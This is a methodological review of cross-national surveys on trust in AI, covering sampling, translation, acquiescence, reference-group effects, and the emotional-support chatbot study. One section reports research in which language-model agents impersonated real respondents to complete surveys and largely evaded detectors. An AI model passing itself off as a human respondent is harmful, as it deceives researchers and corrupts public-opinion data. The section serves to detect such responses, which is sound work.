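Gillespie and colleagues removed people who rushed or failed attention checks, and had professional translators translate the questionnaire and different ones translate it back. Cronbach's alpha was at least .81 for every multi-item measure. With so many respondents, even trivial differences are statistically significant, so they reported a difference between countries only if it accounted for at least 3 per cent of the variance. The gap between the two groups of economies remained after they controlled for age and education.

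Their methods appendix describes no test of measurement invariance, however, and none of these checks can replace one. A single bad translation could not produce the whole gap, because the 17 emerging economies use many languages. Translation is also unlikely to explain the difference between Nigeria (5.3) and Britain (3.9), since English is Nigeria's official language. But people can interpret the same English words differently, and only a test of the intercepts would show whether Nigerians and Britons with the same level of trust answer particular items differently.

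The researchers fit a structural equation model to everyone's answers together, with a comparative fit index of .94 and an RMSEA of .03. One set of factors and paths therefore reproduces the correlations in the combined sample fairly well, but the model may not fit in each country, and the intercepts may differ between countries.

In a model with dozens of items, one faulty item would barely change the fit indices. Suppose half the sample comes from countries where trust is 0.64 points higher, and one item also has an intercept 0.5 points higher there. If every item has a loading of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.4, the higher intercept would change that item's correlations with the other trust items by only about .04.

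The model's "trust" factor also combines willingness to trust AI with the belief that AI is trustworthy, which are separate in the headlines. Its paths therefore cannot show what makes people rely on a system they already consider trustworthy.

### People who are not in the panel

Online panels in poorer countries tend to attract people who are younger, richer, more urban and more educated than the general population. University graduates made up 87 per cent of the sample in India and 78 per cent in Nigeria, compared with 31 per cent in Germany.

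The higher share of graduates in the emerging economies explains little, by itself, of the 18-point gap in trust between them and the advanced economies. On average, graduates made up about 59 per cent of respondents in the emerging economies and 47 per cent in the advanced ones. Across the whole survey, 52 per cent of graduates and 39 per cent of other people were willing to trust AI. Twelve more graduates per hundred people would therefore raise trust by only about 1.6 percentage points. This fits the finding that controlling for education made no real difference.

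More seriously, statistical controls cannot show how people outside the panel would have answered. Suppose a panel represents 40 per cent of adults, and 76 per cent of that group are willing to trust AI. If only 39 per cent of the remaining adults are willing, the national figure is 54 per cent. Adjusting for education would not reveal this difference if panel members without a degree were also keener on technology than other people without one.

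*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, suggests that the people missing from Gillespie and colleagues' samples matter. Pew interviewed people face to face in ten countries, including India, Nigeria and Brazil. Fewer than half of Indian adults had heard or read even a little about AI. In Gillespie and colleagues' Indian sample, surveyed only weeks or months earlier, 92 per cent used AI at least every few months, so the two samples are unlikely to represent the same public.

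Pew asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew's survey and the 47-country survey had 23 countries in common, so their results can be roughly compared.

| Average over the 23 shared countries | Nine emerging economies | Fourteen advanced economies |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to trust AI, out of 7 (Gillespie and colleagues) | 4.5 | 3.8 |
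| More excited than concerned (Poushter and colleagues) | 16% | 16% |
| More concerned than excited (Poushter and colleagues) | 32% | 37% |

The emerging economies' lead disappears for excitement and nearly disappears for concern. More people in those economies gave Pew no answer, including about a quarter of respondents in India, but excluding everyone who didn't answer only changes the shares who were mainly excited to 18 and 17 per cent.

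The two surveys more likely differ because of their samples than because one asked about excitement and the other about trust, at least where Pew interviewed people at home. Gillespie and colleagues also asked about emotions, and found that people in emerging economies were both more excited (74 against 51 per cent at least moderately so) and less worried (56 against 64 per cent). People in emerging economies should therefore have been more favourable when weighing the two feelings against each other, but Pew did not find this. Asking a face-to-face sample in India the seven trust questions would settle much of the matter.

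### Benefits or institutions?

Gillespie attributed the gap mainly to AI's benefits, saying that it offers more to people in countries with, for example, too few doctors, and plays a growing part in those countries' economies. The survey gives this some support, since 82 per cent of people in emerging economies had experienced or observed benefits from AI, compared with 65 per cent elsewhere.

Those percentages leave out most of the sample. The researchers asked the question only of people who had experience of the application assigned to them, a share that ranged from 59 per cent for AI in general to 18 per cent for healthcare AI. If the four application groups were equal in size, about 47 per cent of people in emerging economies and 32 per cent in advanced ones answered it. Roughly 38 and 21 per cent of all respondents in those economies would then have reported benefits. The gap remains,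 but both figures are minorities. People who trust AI may also be quicker to notice its benefits.

In the structural model, institutional factors were the strongest predictor of trust, with a path coefficient of .62. These factors were belief that current laws make AI safe and confidence in the organisations that develop and use it. The coefficients were .23 for expected benefits, .11 for knowledge of AI and −.08 for perceived risks. Together, the four predictors explained 79 per cent of the variance in trust. That figure is probably high partly because the questions overlap, since confidence that companies will use AI in the public interest is close to trusting AI.

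Countries that share a language offer another way to compare the explanations, with less interference from translation.

| Country averages | Trust (out of 7) | Expected benefits (out of 5) | Adequacy of safeguards (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 4.3 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Portugal | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Brazil | 4.4 | 3.9 | 4.4 |

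People in the five Spanish-speaking emerging economies expect more benefits from AI than people in Spain do, but they do not trust it more, and they rate current safeguards about the same. Brazilians trust AI more than the Portuguese do, and rate the safeguards higher by the same amount. This pattern is consistent with trust depending more on institutions than on expected benefits. However, the comparison covers only eight countries, and a general liking for AI could raise people's answers about benefits, trust and safeguards alike.

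Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, proposed an institutional explanation for the higher trust in AI in emerging economies. People who live with opaque decisions from above may get used to them, or learn to defer to authority, and so object less to opaque machines. The researchers added each country's score on a 0-to-10 democracy index to the 47 national averages. Trust in AI was 0.18 points lower for each additional point on the index. Accounting for democracy reduced the advantage of emerging economies by 35 to 40 per cent across the three outcomes.

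The result for trust is fragile. Controlling for the samples' demographics, national income and knowledge of AI reduced the difference per point of democracy to 0.04, which was no longer statistically significant, although the results for acceptance and trustworthiness were significant. That analysis has 11 predictors for 47 countries, which is too many to separate their effects reliably. Some of the controls may also remove part of the effect if governments that promote AI also train people to use it.

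Reverse causation is less of a worry, since democracy scores from 2017 gave much the same pattern. But nobody measured deference or habituation. Norway, one of the world's most democratic countries, has the highest trust in AI of any advanced economy. Its people have high confidence in their government's use of AI, as do people in China, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Confidence in institutions could therefore matter whether or not those institutions are democratic. However, some respondents in authoritarian countries may not feel free to express doubts about a technology the state promotes.

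Data on individuals support a modest role for confidence. Rice and Wu (2025), in *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, analysed telephone interviews with 32,330 adults in 20 economies from 2019 and 2020. People with more trust in government, the military, the media, scientists and business leaders were somewhat more likely to call AI a good thing for society. The economy people lived in accounted for only 5 to 7 per cent of the variance in opinion, so most of the disagreement was between people in the same economy. Kiss and Rosa-García had only national averages, which conceal that disagreement.

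Personal differences do not fully explain the differences between countries either. Yankouskaya and colleagues adjusted for trust in online information, optimism, life satisfaction, anxiety and loneliness, and countries still differed by nearly 30 percentage points in willingness to give roles to AI. Part of the remaining difference could come from measurement and sampling, since the survey used only one statement per role and the respondents were again internet users.

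### From 52 to 43 per cent

Gillespie's team had surveyed 17 of the 47 countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Opinion of AI in those countries was less favourable two years later.

| 17 countries | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to rely on AI | 52% (average 4.3 out of 7) | 43% (4.0) |
| See AI as trustworthy | 63% (4.8 out of 7) | 56% (4.6) |
| At least moderately worried | 49% (2.6 out of 5) | 62% (3.0) |
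| Consider safeguards adequate | average 4.0 out of 7 | 4.0 |

Willingness to rely on AI fell by nine percentage points, which is too much to be random sampling error. Each survey had well over ten thousand answers, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.6 of a percentage point. But the average answer fell by only about 0.3 scale points. The percentages moved a lot because the average is close to the cut-off, as with the gap between economies.

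Changes in the samples and the questionnaire are a greater concern than random error. The surveys involved different people, and online panels can change, as Sun and colleagues' two American samples did within six months. Gillespie and colleagues also added and removed items, then recalculated the 2022 and 2024 scores from those that were the same or "substantively similar". Rewording an item can shift the average even if opinion has not changed.

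The pattern of changes suggests that much of the fall is real. If the fall had come only from new panels that were more negative, or less inclined to choose high answers, every score should have dropped. But views of current safeguards stayed the same, and in 16 of the 17 countries people said more strongly than before that assurances such as human oversight would increase their trust. In South Korea, the share who felt excited rose from 57 to 75 per cent.

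Willingness to rely on AI fell in 12 countries but did not change in Finland or South Korea. The largest fall was in Japan, from 43 to 21 per cent, while the Japanese average for trustworthiness hardly changed (4.5 to 4.4). Japanese respondents may have become more cautious about relying on AI even though they still considered it about as trustworthy. A new translation of "willing" could also explain the fall, and ruling this out would require comparing the two Japanese questionnaires.

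Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people who used AI more became more aware of its errors, such as the false statements chatbots sometimes make. But the comparison covers only healthcare AI, human-resources AI and AI in general. It leaves out people who answered about generative AI, because the 2022 survey had no questions on it. Experience with chatbots could have affected people's views of all three categories, or people may have come to understand "AI" differently, perhaps thinking of film recommendations in 2022 and ChatGPT in 2024.

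The random assignment makes it possible to test this. If chatbots changed what people understand by AI, willingness to rely on it should have fallen most among people asked about AI in general, because the healthcare and human-resources groups read descriptions of specific tools, which leave less room for a change of meaning. A fall of the same size in all three groups would better fit a broader loss of trust.

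### The polls of 2026

Newer polls cannot show whether the fall continued, because they measure different attitudes. Two surveys of 37 countries were published five days apart in September 2026. Pew's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) found that people were pessimistic about AI's effects on jobs and economic inequality. Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) found that optimism outweighed concern, though worry was high in Western countries. These findings can both be true, because a person can expect AI to cure diseases and also to put people out of work.

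Poll questions that set hope against fear don't show how often people feel both. In Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), excitement and nervousness were almost equally common worldwide, and often the same people felt both. Pew's 2025 question put such people in its middle category, the most common answer, with a median of 42 per cent. A single question of this kind is useful for tracking the balance of feeling over time but not for predicting reliance, because someone who is both excited and nervous may use a chatbot every day and check everything it produces.

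Ipsos (2026) also added AI chatbots to its Global Trustworthiness Index, along with tech entrepreneurs and personal trainers. The index measures trustworthiness rather than willingness to rely, so it cannot extend the Melbourne series either, but it does let readers compare chatbots with other groups. If people in one country rate everyone generously, the scores for chatbots and personal trainers both rise, so the difference between them is easier to compare across countries than either score alone.

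## Whether trusting people simply agree more

Some people agree with most statements in a questionnaire, whatever the subject. Researchers call this acquiescence, or yea-saying, and it raises scores on every scale where agreement counts as a high answer. It usually has little to do with the attitude under study. Trust may be an exception, because people who readily trust others may also readily accept a statement a stranger has written.

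### Six tests of the idea

Posten and Steinmetz (2022), in *Who's a yea-sayer?*, tested whether people with more habitual trust, a broad tendency to trust others, also agree more in general. They gave two reasons to expect this. Trusting people like to get on with others, and agreeing is almost the only way to be friendly to a researcher they never meet. Trusting people also tend to look for evidence that fits a claim, so they find more reasons to agree with it.

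| Participants | Measure of agreement | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|
| 76,523 people in 51 countries | Average answer to 144 questions in the World Values Survey | .248 |
| 201 online workers | 24 statements about themselves | .272 |
| 200 online workers | The same statements about "the average American" | .314 |
| 200 online workers | Willingness to give the writers of ten film reviews a $5 bonus | .127 |
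| 218 online workers | Keeping the default choice between two unseen advertisements | .170 |
| 242 people on a German campus | Agreement with 20 quiz statements | .158 |

The article gives the average correlation as .194, although the six in the table average .215. Either way, trust accounts for only 4 or 5 per cent of the variance in agreement. Posten and Steinmetz had expected a correlation of .300. The film-review result was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = .073).

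The World Values Survey provided by far the largest sample. Within countries, more trusting people gave higher answers to the 144 questions (a coefficient of 0.099). This is hard to interpret because the questions include how happy people are and how interested they are in politics, and trusting people may really be happier. Between countries, average trust had no significant effect (0.052, with a standard error of 0.055), though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one within countries. The survey therefore provides no good evidence that people in more trusting countries tend to agree more.

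The 24 statements about oneself provide better evidence. Half describe independence ("I enjoy being unique and different from others in many respects") and half describe closeness to others ("If my brother or sister fails, I feel responsible"). The two halves usually do not correlate, so someone who scores high on both is probably just agreeing. Trust correlated with both halves (.183 and .226).

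Yea-saying on the trust scale cannot explain this result. Five of the scale's eight statements express trust and three express distrust, so most of the effect cancels out and a quarter remains. Even if the agreement score measured only yea-saying, and people shifted their answers by the same proportion of each scale, that quarter would produce a correlation of only about .12, not .272.

Posten and Steinmetz asked respondents about the average American rather than about themselves, because trusting people might really see themselves as both independent and close to others. But trusting people think well of others by definition, so they may sincerely believe that the average American values harmony. Trust did correlate more strongly with agreement about closeness (.334) than about independence (.204).

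The other tests also have alternative explanations. A trusting person may be more generous with bonuses. The quiz statements were all true, so people who knew more also agreed more. Each quiz came with the name of a student who supposedly vouched for the statements, and the measure of trust was how trustworthy participants found that name. Participants who trusted the student may have agreed because they believed the student, rather than because they tend to agree with statements in general.

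A modest link between habitual trust and yea-saying still seems likely, but none of the six tests concerned trust in a machine. If the link extends to chatbots, yea-saying distorts trust scales more than other scales. Suppose yea-saying would, on its own, account for a tenth of the variance in both a trust scale and a scale on an unrelated subject, such as enjoyment of cooking. The two scores will correlate at .10 if yea-saying is unrelated to real trust, but at .16 if yea-saying correlates with real trust at .25.

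Correcting for yea-saying would then also remove some of the trust that researchers want to measure. With a correlation of .25, the correction would remove about 6 per cent of the variance in trust, which is tolerable.

### Extremes, midpoints and compatriots

Some people also habitually choose the ends of a rating scale (extreme responding) or the middle (midpoint responding). Extreme responding moves a country's average away from the midpoint, which exaggerates its trust or distrust. Midpoint responding has the opposite effect. Extreme responding does not change the share of people willing to trust AI, because "somewhat willing" and "completely willing" both count, but midpoint responding reduces it.

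In *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?*, Harzing (2017) summarises her earlier comparison of 26 countries. Acquiescence was low in Northern and Western Europe and high in Southern Europe and most of Latin America. Japan had the lowest acquiescence and the most midpoint answers. People in China also chose midpoints often and extremes rarely, while people in India and Malaysia did roughly the reverse.

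These habits could explain some of the results on AI. Avoiding extreme answers may explain why Chinese responses varied less than American ones in the survey by Sun and colleagues. Finland and Japan have the lowest shares of people willing to trust AI in the 47-country survey, at 25 to 28 per cent, but Japan's average of 3.5 is closer to the midpoint of 4 than Finland's 3.2. Japanese respondents may have chosen "neither willing nor unwilling" where Finns chose a firmer refusal.

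A country's response style varies with the answer format and the language of the questionnaire, so researchers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. *Individual and Culture Level Components of Survey Response Styles*, which covers 55 cultural groups in 33 nations, reports that who acquiesces most depends on the answer format. When respondents compared themselves with a described person, acquiescence was strongest in cultures that favour self-reliance. Harzing found more midpoint answers when people answered in English and more extreme answers when they answered in their own language.

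Even someone with no response style has to decide what counts as "high", and under the reference-group effect, people do this by comparing themselves with their compatriots. A person who asks a chatbot for advice once a week might feel adventurous in a country where few people do so, and cautious in one where most people ask every day. If everyone judges this way, real differences between countries shrink or disappear in survey scores.

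*What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* (Heine, Lehman and colleagues, 2002) reported that experts considered East Asians more collectivistic than North Americans, but people's ratings of themselves did not show this. When the researchers changed the group people compared themselves with, the expected difference grew. People from different cultural backgrounds within one country also differed more than people from different countries, presumably because people in the same country shared a standard of comparison.

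*What's Wrong With the Reference Group Effect in Cross-Cultural Research?* (Kusano and Jami, 2025) challenges the idea that people compare themselves only with their compatriots. If they did, people in rich countries should rate their own social and economic status no higher than people in poor countries do. In three large international datasets, people in rich countries clearly rated theirs higher. This is good evidence that the reference group effect does not erase every difference. But differences in national wealth are enormous, and a distortion that leaves them visible could still hide a modest difference in trust.

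Self-rated knowledge of AI seems especially likely to depend on whom people compare themselves with. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed twice, it averaged 2.6 out of 5 in both 2022 and 2024, although the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54 to 67 per cent. People may have learned more but rated themselves against colleagues who had also learned more. Or they may have learned little, since about a third still did not know that common technologies such as social media use AI.

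### A rough check on the 47 countries

Nigeria's average for trust in AI is 5.3 out of 7 and Finland's is 3.2. This gap of 2.1 points is 35 per cent of the scale's range. If the gap existed only because Nigerians tend to choose higher answers, they should also rate the risks of AI 1.4 points higher than Finns do on the five-point risk scale. They rate the risks slightly lower (3.2 against 3.4).

The same holds across all 47 countries, where average trust correlates at about −.25 with perceived risk and .74 with expected benefits. If people simply tended to give high answers, both correlations would have been positive. (The risk correlation uses a rating of 3.5 for France, from one table. Another table has 4.0, probably a misprint.)

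Response style could still explain part of the gap between Nigeria and Finland. Suppose Nigerians really are more favourable to AI, and this lowers their risk ratings by the same share of the scale as it raises their trust ratings. A difference of opinion would then account for 1.2 points of the trust gap, and a preference for high answers for 0.9. That assumption favours the response-style explanation, because perceived risk barely predicted trust in the survey's model, and if the two are unrelated, a preference for high answers would explain none of the gap.

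People in Colombia and Chile rate both the benefits and the risks of AI highly. Benefits average 3.9 out of 5 in both countries, and the risk ratings (3.8 and 3.7) are among the highest in the survey. People there seem more likely to expect both a lot of good and a lot of harm from AI than to choose high answers out of habit. Such a habit should have raised trust as well, but trust averages exactly 4.0 in both countries, the middle of its scale.

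The wording of the questions allows another test of acquiescence. The trust items ask how willing people are to do something, and the risk and benefit items ask how concerned they are or to what extent they expect something. Nobody can raise those scores by agreeing with a statement. The trustworthiness items use an agree–disagree scale, so acquiescence should widen the gaps between countries there. But Nigeria and Finland differ less on trustworthiness (1.6 points) than on trust, and the gap between emerging and advanced economies is almost the same on both (0.63 and 0.64).

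The table compares the six Latin American countries in the survey with 12 in Northern and Western Europe, because Harzing found that these regions differ in acquiescence.

| Average | Form of question | Latin America | Northern and Western Europe | Gap as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | "How willing" | 4.2 out of 7 | 3.8 out of 7 | 7% |
| Trustworthiness | Agree–disagree | 4.9 out of 7 | 4.4 out of 7 | 8% |
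| Knowledge of AI | "To what extent" | 2.9 out of 5 | 2.5 out of 5 | 10% |
| Ability to use AI | Agree–disagree | 5.3 out of 7 | 4.2 out of 7 | 19% |

The form of the question makes almost no difference to opinions of AI, but the gap in how people rate their own skills is nearly twice as large on the agree–disagree scale. Acquiescence could explain the larger gap, though knowledge and ability are different things, and Latin Americans may really be more confident users.

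### Remedies and their costs

In a preliminary analysis, van de Vijver and van Hemert found that acquiescence had a small but systematic effect on survey answers. Even a small effect can matter when comparing countries, because averaging the answers does not remove a habit that most people in a country share. Every remedy for acquiescence also has a drawback.

Researchers can balance a scale by using as many unfavourable statements as favourable ones. If yea-saying adds half a point to each of a person's answers, it raises the favourable items by half a point and, after reversal, lowers the unfavourable ones by the same amount, so the average does not change. However, negatively worded items may form a factor of their own, as they did in the automation scale. Scoring trust and distrust separately, as Scharowski and colleagues recommend, prevents this cancellation because each score then contains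 items worded in only one direction. Balancing also does not correct for extreme responding.

Researchers can ask how reliable the chatbot is, with answers from "not at all reliable" to "completely reliable", instead of asking whether people agree that "The chatbot is reliable". These item-specific answers remove the statement that people might agree with out of habit. But researchers have to write and translate separate answers for each question, and people can still favour the top or the middle of the scale.

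**Anchoring vignettes** are short descriptions of an imaginary person, such as someone who follows a chatbot's tax advice after checking one figure, worded the same for every respondent. Respondents rate how much this person trusts the chatbot, then rate their own trust. If one respondent gives both a 5 and a respondent in another country gives both a 3, their own ratings differ by two points, but each trusts the chatbot about as much as the imaginary person does. The method makes the questionnaire longer, and it fails if people judge themselves by a different standard from the one they use for the imaginary person, or if they understand the description differently from one another.

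Forced-choice questions ask people to rank several options or choose between statements, as in the personality questionnaire that He, Bartram and colleagues used in *Response Styles and Personality Traits*. In a later study by Harzing and 26 collaborators, ranking eliminated acquiescent, extreme and midpoint responding. Moving from five to seven answer options reduced extreme and midpoint responding but did little to reduce acquiescence. Ranking necessarily eliminates these response styles because everyone uses each rank once. For the same reason, it cannot show how much people trust anything. Someone who trusts three chatbots completely and someone who trusts none of them may rank them identically.

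Researchers can **centre** the answers by subtracting each person's average answer from all of that person's answers. Someone who answers 6 to everything then scores zero on trust, and so does someone who answers 3 to everything. This is reasonable if the questions cover unrelated subjects. But if they are all about AI, the person who answers 6 may be enthusiastic about AI, and centring would remove that enthusiasm along with any habit of agreeing.

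A statistical model can include a style factor, which pushes all of a person's answers in the same direction, whatever the items say. *Clusters of cultures* models acquiescence this way in European surveys about family and gender roles. The method needs balanced items or a wide range of subjects, because favourable trust items alone cannot separate the style factor from trust. It also may not improve individual scores, judging by the title of *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores*.

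Item-specific answers are probably the best choice for most chatbot surveys because they take respondents no extra time. Researchers could then add a few balanced statements on unrelated subjects to estimate how much acquiescence remains.

### Careless answers

Some apparent yea-saying is only inattention. *Understanding Acquiescence Bias* (Han, Mikhailova and colleagues, 2026) found that careless responding explains a significant part of the differences in acquiescence between demographic groups. It also found that people who agree with everything without reading will pass an attention check, an item that tells them which answer to choose, if the required answer is "agree". Requiring "disagree" would catch them.

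Gillespie and colleagues removed people who rushed, people who failed both attention checks, and people who failed one and showed other signs of carelessness, such as giving the same answer to many items or answering open questions with nonsense. Posten and Steinmetz excluded nobody, although four of their six samples came from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Researchers have long complained about careless work there.

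### Answers from language models

A newer problem is that people can have a language model answer for them. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, paid 250 Americans to complete a survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025 and recorded their keystrokes. They suspected AI use when people copied survey questions and pasted in outside text, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using AI. On the standard five-minute version, they suspected 8 per cent of participants on Prolific and 84 per cent on Mechanical Turk, but they could not confirm these suspicions.

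The usual checks would have missed many of these people. Language models pass ordinary attention checks easily, and the suspected users did not finish faster than the others. Their median time was about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Suspected users also gave different answers to six of the nine multiple-choice questions on experience and opinion. They were more comfortable with drones filming them in private spaces such as bedrooms and less supportive of strict rules on data. A survey that included them would therefore underestimate privacy concern. But about 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, while nearly everyone else in the comparison came from Prolific, so part of the difference may be due to the platforms. Some suspected users may also have clicked through the multiple-choice questions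 at random and used AI only for the open ones.

Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk did not solve the problem, because 29 per cent of people then gave irrelevant or one-word answers such as "yes". On Prolific, Xu and Malkin asked 50 people not to use AI and suspected none of them of using it, compared with four of the 50 people they did not ask. That difference could be due to chance, but the request is easy to add.

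None of the participants appeared to use an agent, a program that can read and fill in a web page by itself. Xu and Malkin tested several agents separately and found that the agents often disclosed that they were AI and declined surveys meant for people. An agent told to imitate a person would be harder to detect.

Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) tested the harder case, in which a machine imitates a real respondent, in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*. They had a language model write a profile of a real respondent from that person's answers, then had an agent complete the whole survey as that person. They measured how often a detector gave a random machine-written response a higher suspicion score than a random human one, so .50 is no better than guessing. The best existing detectors scored .79 to .93 on text that a model had written without a profile, but averaged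 only .61 on the imitations.

The researchers' own method reached .75 by comparing each respondent with a few people known to be human. The agents answered more of the optional questions than people did. Their answers varied less in length, were rarely very short and stayed closer to the wording of the question. When the researchers told the agents to skip questions and write less, the figure fell to .66.

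Even .75 is too low for removing people automatically. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of humans, the method caught 28 per cent of the imitations. If 80 out of 1,000 respondents were agents, the researcher would flag about 22 of them and 46 real people, so two thirds of those removed would be human.

The method also needs text from several open-ended answers, but most trust scales collect only ratings, such as a number from 1 to 7. Researchers can add open questions and record whether respondents paste their answers, but this check would miss an agent that types them.

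Chatbot responses are especially hard to handle in surveys of trust in AI, because people who let a chatbot answer for them are relying on it. Removing these people probably excludes some of the most trusting members of the sample, but keeping them means counting the chatbot's answers as public opinion. If 8 per cent of responses come from chatbots and average 5.5 for trust, while the other responses average 4.0, the survey's average will be 4.12, and a larger sample will not correct this error.

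## Emotional support from chatbots in seven countries

Surveying only chatbot users can also overstate public trust in AI. *From Chatbots to Confidants*, by Natalia Amat-Lefort, Mert Yazan and colleagues, studies emotional support from chatbots in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Spain, Italy and the Netherlands, and it surveyed only users.

The survey company Qualtrics collected 4,641 valid responses from its online panel in November 2025. A single question identified 1,343 users, people who had used an AI chatbot for emotional support. The questionnaire defined emotional support as managing stress, processing emotions or personal reflection. The other 3,298 respondents gave their demographic details but did not rate chatbots. Software translated the English questionnaire into five languages, and native speakers edited the translations.

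### What went into the scores

Users rated each statement from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The researchers combined the answers into three scores, two of which merge attitudes that other surveys measure separately.

| Score | What it combines | Sample items |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and privacy | 4 trust items, 6 privacy items | "Overall, I trust the chatbot"; "I feel confident that my interactions with the chatbot are private" |
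| Usage intention | 4 attitude items, 3 items on reported use | "Overall, my attitude toward using the chatbot is favorable"; "I use the chatbot frequently for wellbeing/emotional support" |
| Perceived benefits | Practical and emotional benefits | "I feel that I can express my feelings openly without fear of judgment" |

The privacy items measure perceived privacy rather than privacy concern, and two of the six aren't about privacy. One is about whether the chatbot explains its limitations, and the other is about whether it advises people when to seek professional help. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*, a follow-up by the same researchers on the same users, dropped both items because they loaded weakly on the privacy factor.

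Merging trust with privacy reduces random error by using ten answers instead of four, and users may hardly distinguish the two attitudes when they confide in a chatbot. In the follow-up, the heterotrait-monotrait ratio between trust and privacy was .82, even without the two stray items. But a correlation of .82 leaves about a third of the variance unshared, and the merged score hides any difference between the two attitudes. For example, if users in one country average 4.0 for trust and 3.5 for privacy, and users in another average 3.4 and 3.9, both countries score 3.7 because privacy supplies six of the ten items.

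Because the merged score combines perceived privacy with trust, it also can't be used to test whether privacy leads to trust. The follow-up measured the two separately and found a path coefficient of .486 from privacy to trust, the strongest of the four paths to trust. The wording may have raised that coefficient, since one privacy item begins "I trust the chatbot".

"Usage intention" is a misleading name for the second merged score. The Technology Acceptance Model treats attitude and use as separate steps with intention between them, but this score averages attitude and use without measuring intention. The closest item is "I feel motivated to continue using the chatbot regularly", which describes a present feeling rather than a plan. The score is a reasonable summary of how involved people are with a chatbot, but it can be similar for people with different attitudes and habits. Someone who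 likes the chatbot very much (5 on every attitude item) but rarely uses it (2 on every use item) scores 3.7, while someone who relies on it daily (5) with mixed feelings (3) scores 3.9.

Neither the article nor its appendices report the reliability of the merged scores. The follow-up gives good alphas for trust (.859), privacy (.896) and reported use (.869) as separate scales. It leaves out the attitude items, so there is still no evidence that attitude and use form a single scale.

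### Higher scores in English

| Country | Trust and privacy | Usage intention | Perceived benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4.30 | 4.22 | 4.39 |
| United States | 4.14 | 4.17 | 4.24 |
| France | 3.67 | 3.69 | 3.95 |
| Germany | 3.65 | 3.68 | 3.87 |
| Italy | 3.63 | 3.53 | 3.89 |
| Spain | 3.60 | 3.64 | 3.91 |
| Netherlands | 3.49 | 3.42 | 3.75 |

British and American users scored significantly higher than users in every continental country on all three measures. Dutch users scored lowest on all three, but never significantly lower than Italian users.

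British users were also younger and better educated than most others, so Amat-Lefort and colleagues used an ordinal mixed model to adjust for age, gender, education, religion, marital status and social standing. An ordinal model uses the order of the five answers without assuming they are evenly spaced. It places people on a continuous hidden scale, with four cut-points that divide it into the five answers. Each characteristic moves a person up or down that scale by a fixed amount.

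The model is "mixed" because it treats the countries' shifts, unlike the effects of the other characteristics, as draws from a normal distribution whose variance it estimates. For trust and privacy, the shift was +0.81 in the UK and −0.54 in the Netherlands. This difference of 1.35 means that a British user's odds of answering above any given cut-point are 3.9 times those of a Dutch user with the same characteristics. If the Dutch user has a 50 per cent chance of agreeing with a statement, the British user has a 79 per cent chance, and a 10 per cent chance of strongly agreeing rises to 30 per cent.

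Differences between countries accounted for 6.1 per cent of the variance in trust and privacy, 5.0 per cent in usage intention and 4.2 per cent in perceived benefits. The trust and privacy figure is 0.214 / (0.214 + 3.29), where 0.214 is the variance between countries and 3.29 is the model's fixed value for the remaining variance in individual answers. All three percentages are imprecise because they rest on only seven countries.

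Country and demographics matter about equally, and neither explains much about an individual answer. The published coefficients and the number of users in each group imply a variance of about 0.19 for all the demographic characteristics together, ignoring any overlap between them. The article concludes from the low percentages above that demographics explain most of the variation, but the 3.29 covers everything the model cannot explain, including personality and random error.

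Differences between countries account for more of the variation in people's average scores, because averaging cancels out much of the random error. Before adjusting for demographics, the national averages and standard deviations imply that these differences account for about 15 per cent of the variation in trust and privacy, 13 per cent in usage intention and 11 per cent in perceived benefits.

### What a country effect contains

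The country effect includes everything that users in one country have in common, so it is not a measure of culture. British and American users answered the original English questionnaire and everyone else answered a translation, so translation could explain part of the gap between English-speaking and continental users. The researchers suggest another explanation, that chatbots may work better in English.

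Acquiescence is a less likely explanation. Agreeing with any item in the three scores counts in the chatbot's favour, so a national tendency to agree would raise all three. But Harzing found more acquiescence in Southern Europe than in Northern and Western Europe, and neither Spain nor Italy scores significantly higher than Germany here.

A test of measurement invariance could show whether particular items work differently in translation, but the article reports none. The follow-up grouped the countries into three regions and tested loadings but not intercepts. The loadings did not differ significantly between regions (p = .294), which supports comparing how trust relates to other attitudes, but not comparing average trust. A fault in the Dutch translation could also go unnoticed, because the follow-up grouped the Dutch answers with the French and German ones.

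The follow-up's evidence for its factor structure is weaker than it appears, because the researchers probably tested the structure partly on the same people whose answers had suggested it. They explored the structure in one random half of the users and say they confirmed it in the other half, 672 people. But the reported RMSEA of .048 is consistent with the chi-square only if the sample was all 1,343 users. With 672, the RMSEA would be .068.

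Separate scales allowed the follow-up to compare paths between groups. For example, perceived privacy was more strongly related to trust among women (.516) than among men (.368). The follow-up made 130 comparisons (ten paths for each of 13 pairs of groups), of which six or seven would be significant by chance alone. It found far more significant differences than that, so some are probably real, but the one between women and men (p of about .015) could easily be a false positive.

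### Ten answers from one person

Country is the only random effect in the published models, so they don't account for which answers came from the same person. This matters if people contributed more than one observation each, and the standard errors suggest that each answer was counted separately. In the trust and privacy model, the standard error for gender is .034. It would be about .10 with 1,343 observations and about .03 with ten answers from each of 1,343 people. For usage intention, which has seven items, the standard error is .041. This is 1.21 times as large, close to the ratio of 1.20 (the square root of 10/7) expected if each answer counted separately.

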